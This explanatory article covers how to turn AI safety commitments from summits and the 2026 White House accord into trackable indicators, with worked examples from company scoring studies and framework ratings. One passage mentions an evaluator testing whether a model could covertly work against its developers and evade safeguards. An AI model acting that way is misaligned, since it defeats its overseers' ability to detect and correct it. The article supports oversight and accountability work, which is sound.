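# Key performance indicators for AI safety commitments and their review across countries and companies

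## AI safety commitments and how they are tracked

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies and governments to keep AI systems from causing harm. A company may promise to test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and a government may promise to set up a body that can check such tests. Most of these promises date from 2023 or later. They mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all of the well-known promises are voluntary.

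Tracking a commitment means checking regularly how far the signatory has carried it out. The vocabulary of tracking comes from managers and public officials, who have long done this in other fields.

### The terms, in a hospital

Suppose a hospital announces that patients in its emergency department will wait less. That is a commitment, meaning a public promise to do something, whether or not the law requires it. Nobody can check this one, because the hospital hasn't said which wait it means or what period it will compare against.

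The managers make the promise checkable by choosing an indicator, which is a defined quantity or a yes/no question with a stated source. Here it might be the median number of minutes between a patient's arrival and the first examination by a doctor, as recorded by the admissions computer. The definition matters because measuring from when a nurse first speaks to the patient, instead of from arrival, would lower the figure without shortening anyone's wait.

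If the median was 180 minutes in January, when the hospital began measuring, then 180 minutes is the baseline. The managers commit to reducing the median to 90 minutes by the end of the following year, and that value and date together are the target. If the median is 150 minutes in June, the hospital is a third of the way to the target.

A hospital can produce hundreds of indicators, more than its board will read. Its key performance indicators (KPIs) are the few that the board chooses to represent overall progress and reports at regular intervals. Indicators also differ in what they measure. Structure indicators show whether a rule or body exists, such as whether the hospital has a triage nurse on every shift. Process indicators show whether it is used, such as the share of patients the nurse sees within ten minutes. Outcome indicators show the results, such as the number of patients who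 get worse while they wait. Structure indicators are usually the easiest to check and the least informative about what happens to patients.

The next step is a periodic review, in which reviewers such as the board, an inspectorate or doctors from other hospitals compare the figures with the target and with other hospitals' figures, and ask for explanations. Any shortfall they find is called a gap. The hospital may have made no promise about a problem, made a promise and not carried it out, or taken a step such as opening a new triage desk without evidence that anyone waits less.

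Most AI commitments are still at the stage of the hospital's announcement.

### The main commitments, 2023 to 2026

The series began in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the Biden administration on eight promises, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Under the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and publish a report on every significant new release. The promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4, and would last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined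 that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Governments made their first joint promise on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to study the risks together and build national policies in response.

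In the same autumn, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued a code of conduct for AI companies under the Hiroshima AI Process. Courthouse News described the code as voluntary, with 11 points. A voluntary framework for reporting on it came later.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced separate texts for companies and for governments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 companies, among them China's Zhipu.ai, South Korea's Naver and Samsung and France's Mistral AI, alongside the large American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. According to the law firm Freshfields, every framework was to state the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model that it could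 not keep below them. The number of signatories later rose to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Separately, 27 countries and the EU, this time without China, signed a ministerial statement. They agreed that a model able to give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons could pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

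The Paris summit followed in February 2025. Sixty-one countries, including China and India, initially signed a statement in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, as Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reported. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, and the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* listed priorities including access for poorer countries and the avoidance of market concentration, so safety had become one topic among several.

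Safety became even less prominent in New Delhi on 18 and 19 February 2026. The declaration there mainly concerns access to computing resources, skills, science and economic growth. Its 89 original endorsers were 87 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. Companies separately signed two voluntary commitments in New Delhi. Under one of them, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, they will gather evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity.

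Severe risk returned to the agenda in September 2026, just before the annual gathering of world leaders at the United Nations. Twenty-two leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. They asked governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and UN member states to explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The Jakarta Post noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing at the launch. The White House produced its own accord the same month.

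The newest set of commitments is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, which governments and companies signed together. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training. Policy makers promised safe channels for whistleblowers.

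Published versions of the Paris Call differ, so anyone tracking it must first decide which one to use. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories, including Sakana AI, which is absent from the Dutch list. Of the two texts, only the Dutch one includes "verification" among the areas that need immediate results. This difference is probably innocent, since the signatories had left the statement open and were still updating it, but it matters for tracking because verification is the issue.

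### Dates, measures and follow-up

The Seoul commitments stand out among the company promises because they had a deadline. Companies were to publish their frameworks by the February 2025 summit in France, which provides a yes/no indicator of whether each company published one in time. The companies also promised to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments, but set no schedule for this. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that discussion at the Paris summit focused more on AI's benefits than its risks, and that this put the future of the Seoul goals in doubt.

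The White House commitments have no deadlines, because the companies made them with immediate effect, and no procedure for checking compliance. On the day of the announcement, an Associated Press report published by PBS News, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), noted that some of the promises involved outside oversight but didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. One or two of the eight commitments can still be checked. For example, outsiders can see whether a company has published a report on a significant new model it released. Others, such as the promise to "prioritize" research on societal risks, are hard for an outsider to assess, and the researchers who later scored the companies had to write their own rubric first.

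The government texts have even less substance. The table lists what each contains, alongside the position of three countries that matter a great deal to the outcome.

| Government text | US | China | UK | Date, measure or follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A further meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Proposals on risk thresholds, due before the summit in France |
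| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | No | No figure or deadline in the reported priorities |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 (at launch) | No | No | No | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | No | Yes | A common evaluation framework and standard format for findings, undated |

The number of signatures would be an easy KPI to track but a poor one. New Delhi has by far the most endorsers but gives them almost nothing to carry out. The September call asks for much more and has a quarter as many endorsers, but according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the capability thresholds at which governments would step in.

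The New Delhi declaration has drawn the sharpest criticism over tracking. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) faults it for failing to establish any mechanism to track the implementation of voluntary commitments. The declaration's text supports this criticism (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). It contains no deadlines or quantities, gives no body a duty to report back, and does not set a date for the next meeting. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The closest it comes to follow-up is its last sentence, where the endorsers look forward to "continued cooperation for translating these aspirations into concrete actions".

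The criticism may even be too mild, because the declaration contains hardly any promises to track. Its endorsers mostly "take note" of initiatives, such as a charter on access to AI resources, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on workforce development. Taking note of a charter does not commit a country to following it. However, the declaration was probably meant to win wide agreement, and the initiatives it mentions could still adopt their own plans and measures.

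Hickok and colleagues make a broader criticism, which is harder to answer, that the summits lack a permanent secretariat, a settled way of choosing the next host, and an accountability framework that carries deliverables from one summit to the next. Even a well-drafted promise with a deadline, like the one from Seoul, falls due at a summit with a new host and a new agenda.

### Company promises and government promises

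Companies and governments make different safety commitments because they control different things. A company decides which tests to run on a model, who sees the results, how well to protect the weights and whether to release the model. Most of the evidence is inside the company, so outsiders depend on what it publishes, on external testing (by people who do not work there) or on audits, which are independent checks that the company's controls exist and work as it says. Governments decide on laws, budgets, testing institutes and channels for reporting incidents. Much of this is on the public record, but it is harder to tell whether a law or institute has any effect.

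Tracking only governments or only companies gives a misleading picture, because many of their promises depend on each other. The White House commitments were to lapse once regulation on the same issues came into force, so how long they lasted depended on lawmakers. The Paris Call is a clearer example, since its signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. In a country where no authority has done so, a company can keep this commitment without meeting any standard. Conversely, a government may found a testing institute and score well on a structure indicator for it, while companies decline to hand over their models.

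Company and government commitments also have different gaps. Google signed the White House and Seoul commitments but not the Paris Call, which the US government did not sign either. The Paris Call therefore creates no promise for Google at the company or national level. A table of kept and broken promises would leave that entry blank, and a review has to count the blank as a gap.

Opinions differ on whether AI safety commitments are worth tracking while they remain voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the content of the Paris Call, but that such agreements fail without regulators and people to follow up on them. Indicators cannot enforce commitments, but they can show whether those commitments have been met.

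### Whether an official set of KPIs exists

As of 5 December 2026, none of the summit and leaders' texts above contains or refers to an official, agreed set of KPIs for AI safety commitments. Narrower official sets may well exist for a single law or for the members of one organisation. Two statements from autumn 2026 suggest that no common set exists.

In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, called on the UN to develop "a common reference baseline for safety", meaning a minimum set of shared rules rather than a starting value. The two had led the safety strand of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July, so they were likely to know what governments had agreed. They wanted the UN to assemble the baseline from existing material, including the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments, the OECD's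 AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. If governments had not yet agreed on the rules, they can hardly have agreed on how to measure compliance with them.

Seven weeks later the signatories of the Paris Call promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format in a public repository. They set no date. If they build the repository, outsiders will be able to compare test results from different models, which would be useful. But it would not show whether a government had opened its whistleblower channel or a company had given its safety staff "adequate resources".

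## Turning a written commitment into an indicator

Anyone who wants to track the promises described above must first rewrite them as indicators. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a company has kept the White House commitment on model weights, for example. A good indicator is narrow enough that they would usually agree. The rewriting takes six steps.

1. Split the text into single actions. The promise on model weights contains three: store the weights in a secure environment, run a programme to detect insider threats, and limit access to staff whose jobs require it. A company can do one without the others, so each action needs its own indicator.
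2. Name who must act, and on what. "The industry" cannot keep a promise, but Microsoft can. The indicator also has to identify the model or system that the promise covers.
3. Write a yes/no test, and list the near misses that do not count. For access to weights, a rule about who may see the company's source code is a near miss.
4. State what evidence counts, and what a scorer should record after finding none.
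5. Fix a date. If the promise has no deadline, the tracker has to choose a cut-off and make clear that the company never agreed to it.
6. Set a rule for "not applicable", in case a company has, say, no model weights to guard. It is best to do this before scoring, because afterwards everyone can see whom the rule favours.

### Thirty tests from eight commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, followed most of these steps for the eight White House commitments of 2023. They turned each commitment into two to seven indicators, 30 in all, with wording taken directly from the White House text. They then scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Each of the 16 companies received a 1 or 0 on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

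The researchers accepted as evidence only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They gathered the documents by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more, and they recorded a source and a quotation for each score. They gave a company a 1 if they found enough public documentation to show that it had done what it promised, and a 0 otherwise, so a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence would also get a 0. This rule is strict, since only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues defend it by arguing that the companies control their own scores, because they decide what to disclose.

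The mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, or four. Apple had only about five months between signing and the cut-off, while every other company had at least 15. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Part of that gap comes from the rubric, because forum membership alone earned two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a body that shares information on risks.

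Some scores depend heavily on how the researchers split a commitment into indicators. The White House commitments let a company reward outsiders who report flaws either by setting up bounties, contests or prizes for its AI systems or by including those systems in an existing bug bounty programme. Wang and colleagues turned these options into two indicators, so a company that did only one, as the text allowed, scored 50%. The average for this commitment was 34.4%. Eight of the 16 companies did at least one, so a single indicator that accepted either would have given an average of 50%.

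Scores also depend on how strict each test is. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored 0 for internal red-teaming, because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security, the areas listed in the commitment. The score is defensible, but a reader who sees only the 0 may assume that Salesforce did nothing. All 16 companies passed the much looser test of belonging to a forum on safety standards, because they had all joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

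The choice of model can matter just as much. Microsoft signed the July 2023 text, which covers only models stronger than any then available. Wang and colleagues scored every company on its flagship model and took Microsoft's to be Phi-4, a small model. A strict reader could argue that Microsoft never made a promise about Phi-4. The researchers chose flagship models because the version that eight more companies signed in September refers to each company's own most advanced model, and using one rule for every company makes comparison easier.

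### Why "empower trust and safety teams" was hard to score

In the seventh commitment, the companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse of the companies' products. The text contains no headcount, budget or decision right for a scorer to check. Wang and colleagues' test required a company to name such a team and to show in its documents that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

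Only Google and Inflection passed. They had described trust and safety assessments before a model's launch, and teams with authority to use a full range of tools against malicious actors. OpenAI failed because it had a Safety and Security Committee but no published mention of a trust and safety team. Anthropic failed although it had made faster safety work a company-wide goal. Inflection may have given its safety staff more power than OpenAI or Anthropic did, but its score is only evidence that it had written something that met the test.

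The paper also gives two versions of the test. In the body, a team needs resources "and/or" authority, but the appendix that lists the criteria requires both. A company whose safety team can block a launch, but which has published nothing about the team's budget, would pass the first version and fail the second.

Two people would nearly always give the same answer to the question "Does a published company document give a named team the authority to delay or stop the release of a model?" The question leaves out much of what "empower" in the original commitment might mean, including whether the team has ever used its authority. That omission matters, but any test of such a vaguely worded commitment would leave something out. Wang and colleagues question whether commitments this vague mean anything.

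### What 75.6% agreement means

Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%). That figure overstates how reliable the scoring was, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time.

Suppose that each rater said yes to a random 53% of the pairs. Both would say yes on 0.53 × 0.53 = 28.1% of the pairs, and both would say no on 0.47 × 0.47 = 22.1%. They would agree on 50.2% without having read a single document. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of rater agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

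κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.254 / 0.498 ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 0 means that the raters agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. The kappa for these two raters was about 0.5.

The 53% is an assumption, since it is the share of yes answers among the final scores, and the raters may have given more or fewer at first. This matters little for the conclusion. The raters disagreed on 24.4% of the pairs, so their shares of yes answers differed by at most 24.4 points, and even the most favourable combination within that limit gives a kappa of only 0.54. Wang and colleagues call the raters' agreement "substantial", but on the scale for kappa that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, "substantial" begins at 0.61, and 0.51 is "moderate".

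The final scores are probably more reliable than a kappa of 0.51 suggests, because all four researchers discussed and settled all 117 disagreements, refining the criteria as they went. But 117 disagreements come to about seven of the 30 indicators per company, and a different team might have settled some of them differently. Only one indicator separates OpenAI from Anthropic, Anthropic from Google, and Google from Microsoft, so the order of those four is uncertain, though the gap of 21 indicators between OpenAI and Apple is reliable.

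Wang and colleagues attribute much of the initial disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. The team behind a new tracker can find such problems with little effort by having two people score a few companies first. The team can then rewrite any indicator on which the two keep disagreeing before they score the rest.

### When a promise does not apply

Wang and colleagues gave full marks for the commitment on watermarking and provenance (ways of marking or tracing AI-made content) to the eight of 16 companies that did not make models that generate audio or images. The average score for this commitment was 92.2%, the highest of the eight commitments. Among the companies that did make such models, the researchers reported an average of 83.9%, although their published scores give 84.4%. Six of these companies also got 100%, while Apple got 0%.

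The same rule explains a discrepancy in the results on model-weight security. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the detailed results, and both figures remain in the revised version of the paper. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The 17% average includes Palantir as one of eleven companies that scored zero. In the table of scores behind the 22.9%, Palantir has 100%, the only perfect score, because it is not a frontier model developer and so receives the points by default.

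A tracker can handle a company in three ways when a promise does not apply to it. The table shows how each affects the two averages, recalculated from the published scores.

| Rule for "not applicable" | Model-weight security | Watermarking |
|---|---|---|
| Count as yes | 22.9% | 92.2% |
| Count as no | 16.7% | 42.2% |
| Leave the company out | 17.8% | 84.4% |

When a commitment does not apply to a company, the best rule is to leave that company out, so that the average covers only companies with something to do. This also changes how companies compare. Adobe and Inflection both scored 37% overall, but Adobe earned its four watermarking points with working tools, while Inflection received them by default. Excluding those four indicators, Inflection passes 7 of 26, or 27%. Across all the companies, about 35 of the 256 yes answers came from the default rule, and removing them lowers the mean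 from 53% to about 50%. How to combine indicators into a single score is a separate problem, and solving it would not correct points given by default.

Deciding who is exempt is harder. The researchers gave Palantir the benefit of the doubt on model weights but scored it zero on red-teaming, although a company without a frontier model has little to red-team either. Meta's zero for model-weight security is also doubtful, because the promise covers proprietary and unreleased weights, and the researchers scored Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta had published. Meta presumably had unreleased models too, so it wasn't exempt, but scorers need a written rule for such cases.

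### The White House accord as five indicators

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI) is a good test of the six steps because it began as prose and gained deadlines two months later. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported. It is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

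The companies agreed to four layers of control, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. They will run "robust internal controls" to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend) and to ensure that the models do not hack other systems. They will "empower" an internal team to check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also check this. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

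In that form the accord is about as hard to score as the commitments of 2023. It uses "empower" again, and none of its four layers has a date. The National Law Review points out that the accord does not define an independent auditor, set required qualifications or testing methods, or require the results to be published. The accord also has no penalty for a company that does nothing.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed dates with them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. Each can become one indicator, which gives 30 scores across six companies.

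| Deadline | Yes/no test | Can an outsider decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Has the company named an internal team that monitors model safety? | Yes, if the company publishes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Has the company or the auditor confirmed a signed agreement for external assessment of the company's safety controls? | Yes, but not whether the auditor is independent |
| 31 December 2026 | Has the company published a roadmap for technical safety controls, with dates? | Yes |
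| 31 January 2027 | Are minimum internal standards for those controls in force? | No, except on the company's word |
| 31 January 2027 | Has an independent board committee met to review compliance? | Only if the company reports the meeting |

The roadmap makes the best indicator of the five. The companies promised to announce it, so any company that has announced nothing by the end of the year has not met the commitment, and nobody has to guess at what happened in private. The internal team is nearly as easy to check, because the companies now have to "form" a team instead of empowering one. But that wording also makes the promise weaker, since a company that already has a safety team can pass without changing anything, whether or not the team has any power.

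The two January indicators are harder. Nobody has published what the "minimum" standards must contain, so a company could adopt a single page of standards on 30 January and truthfully report that it had met the deadline. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January, so a company whose committee doesn't meet can reply that it aimed to. A tracker should still score whether the meeting took place, with a note that a "no" is a missed aim and not necessarily a broken promise.

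The accord's most important action is the audit, which is meant to establish whether the controls work, but Stan reports that the accord sets no deadline for finishing it. A company that hires an auditor on 31 December can leave the assessment "in progress" indefinitely and remain in compliance. An indicator for completed audits would therefore have no date after which an unfinished audit counts as a failure. The tracker can set a review date, such as the end of 2027, as long as it presents the date as its own and doesn't describe a company that misses it as having broken its commitment.

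xAI signed the accord in September, but the December statement lists SpaceX in its place. Both are Elon Musk's companies, so the tracker has to establish which one's board committee and safety team to look for. All five indicators should apply to Nvidia, with none marked "not applicable". Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker and the accord concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, but the signatories also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

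### Progress by early December 2026

The first deadline is more than three weeks away, so a tracker should record most of the 30 scores as "not yet due" and keep that entry separate from "no". Two companies have already taken steps relevant to the auditor indicator.

OpenAI has the clearer case. It announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that this work supports its commitments under the accord, which the blogger thezvi found plausible in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's task is the closest to what the accord describes. It will examine whether a model could work covertly against its developers and whether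 OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo plans to place six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. If the work began soon after the announcement, the reports should appear around spring 2027, a more useful date than any in the accord.

The December commitment is to "hire" an auditor. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, so it doesn't count if "hire" means "pay". The September wording, under which a company works with an auditor or evaluator, makes a better test, and by that test OpenAI has met the deadline six weeks early.

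On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot programme as much more restrictive than that. The same agreements therefore satisfy the accord but, for now, not Altman's pledge, and a tracker that merged the two into "allows external testing" would hide the difference.

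Anthropic also has an outside evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. The announcement came eleven days before the accord, so the agreement with Accenture can satisfy the December deadline but can't be a result of the accord. A scorer measuring whether the accord changed anything should record the agreement as part of the baseline.

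Accenture's independence is a separate question. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although it thinks pooled or government money should fund such work in the long run. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators. Under these, an evaluator should not belong to a frontier AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture therefore appears to fail the letter's condition on other business, but nothing in the accord excludes Accenture.

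Anthropic scores a yes for having an external auditor, but its score for having an independent one depends on a definition that the signatories haven't written. A tracker could use the definition in the letter, but it should publish that definition before 31 December and apply it to all six companies, including OpenAI and its four assessors.

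## Indicators for AI companies

The White House accord's published deadlines end on 31 January 2027, and only six companies signed it. A tracker meant to run for years needs indicators that apply to every frontier developer, regardless of what it has signed. The table defines five candidate indicators.

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable framework | Companies whose published safety framework gives, for every risk it covers, a threshold outsiders could check and an action that follows from crossing it | The 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments | The frameworks |
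| Independent testing | Major releases that outsiders with no financial tie to the company tested beforehand | All major releases in the year | Reports published with each model (system cards) and company answers to surveys |
| External audit | Companies with an outside audit of adherence to their framework, finished in the past 12 months, and a published summary | Companies with a framework | The published summaries |
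| Evaluation before internal use | Models the company tested for dangerous capabilities before its staff began using them widely | All models in wide internal use that year | Company disclosures |
| Weakened commitments | Commitments the company weakened or withdrew, split by whether it gave notice and reasons | Commitments in the previous version | Old and new versions, side by side |

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

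METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and has kept a list of them since. An early edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven, including one from xAI that was still marked as a draft. NVIDIA's framework brought the total to twelve by December 2025, when METR updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), its comparison of the texts. So 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories, or 60%, have kept the simplest part of their promise, which was to publish a framework. IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counted neither. 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing.

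The Midas Project, a watchdog group, opened a public report card on the promised frameworks when they were due in February 2025, and was disappointed by both their number and their quality. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework as of 3 June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

The share of companies with a framework depends on which companies are counted. The UK government was still adding names to its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline, so a scorer must decide whether late joiners face the same deadline. Two important Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed, so a count of Seoul signatories omits them. Five of the nine leading developers in the AI Safety Index have a framework. A tracker could reasonably report the share for both the Seoul signatories and the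 Index developers.

### What the twelve frameworks contain

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them against thresholds, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Each score is one of seven values from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

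The scores are low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42, an Abu Dhabi company, with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each got 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an aspirational benchmark, so 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic manages a third of its risks.

The "peer ceiling" is a more useful number. It is the total score of an imaginary company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion. That company would score 51%, nearly three times the median, and 75% on governance. It would have OpenAI's safety advisory group, G42's risk committee and yearly external audits, Anthropic's protections for staff who report breaches, and NVIDIA's safety drills. These are ordinary management practices, and it's hard to see a technical reason for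 a large developer to lack them.

The 51% figure is probably too low. The published ceiling for the risk analysis group is 28%, which is exactly OpenAI's own score, but OpenAI did not score best on every criterion in the group. On stating how secure a model must be at each capability level, G42 scored 90% and OpenAI 10%. A ceiling built from the best scores must therefore be higher than 28%. Because the four groups count equally, every four points missing from this group lower the total by one point.

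Some of the best practices may also be unreliable promises. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the leading five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with weaker models may promise more because they expect less pressure to deliver. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

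The study grew out of SaferAI's public ratings. The first ratings, in 2024, counted everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers. The study counts only the framework, because research may describe a one-off experiment and large companies publish more. A company's result could therefore differ between the 2024 ratings and the study even if the company changed nothing.

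Differences in scope also explain most of the disagreement with other raters. Meta scores a point more than Google DeepMind in the study, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers wider safety practice, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta wrote the more explicit framework, while Google DeepMind did more of the safety work that appears outside the frameworks. The AI Safety Index reviewers, who used SaferAI's indicators but assigned their own grades, also put Google DeepMind ahead.

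All these scores date quickly. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### Thresholds that outsiders could check

METR found capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, in nine of the twelve frameworks. A threshold meets the measurable-framework indicator only if the company specifies a test, the result that counts as crossing the threshold, and what the company will do if that happens.

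Few AI companies' safety thresholds are both numerical and tied to specific safeguards. In evidence gathered by the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's thresholds are all qualitative. OpenAI's are too, except that it treats AI self-improvement as critical when a generational improvement in its models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic has partly quantified its threshold for automated research but not the one for weapons. Meta uses benchmark scores for some cyber risks but discloses no figures for chemical and biological ones. xAI sets numerical thresholds but doesn't tie them to any particular safeguard, so crossing one has no stated consequence.

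None of these five companies would pass on every risk it covers. Of the other four with thresholds, Microsoft describes its own as qualitative, which leaves Magic, G42 and Amazon. Magic describes its capability levels as illustrative. The indicator is therefore at most 3 out of 20, and probably zero.

The indicator's main weakness is that a threshold can be easy to check but poorly chosen. A company could set the number too high or attach it to a test that measures the danger poorly. Anthropic (2026), explaining the latest rewrite of its framework, reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. These results no longer support a claim that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high either. A framework that required stronger safeguards at a score of 80% on such a test would satisfy the indicator without establishing whether the risk is high.

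The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers, so the indicator demands nothing exotic.

### Testing by outsiders with no financial tie

The AI Safety Index looked at one flagship model from each of nine companies, as of spring 2026. Its evidence provides a first value for an indicator of independent testing.

| Model | Outside testers before release | Financial tie |
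|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | None for the government institutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated, but the tester is a government body |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Google DeepMind pays testers |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Eight firms, including Apollo Research, Deloitte and Scale AI | Meta owns a large stake in Scale AI |
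| Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5, Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | None disclosed | – |

OpenAI passes and Anthropic almost certainly does, which gives two out of nine.

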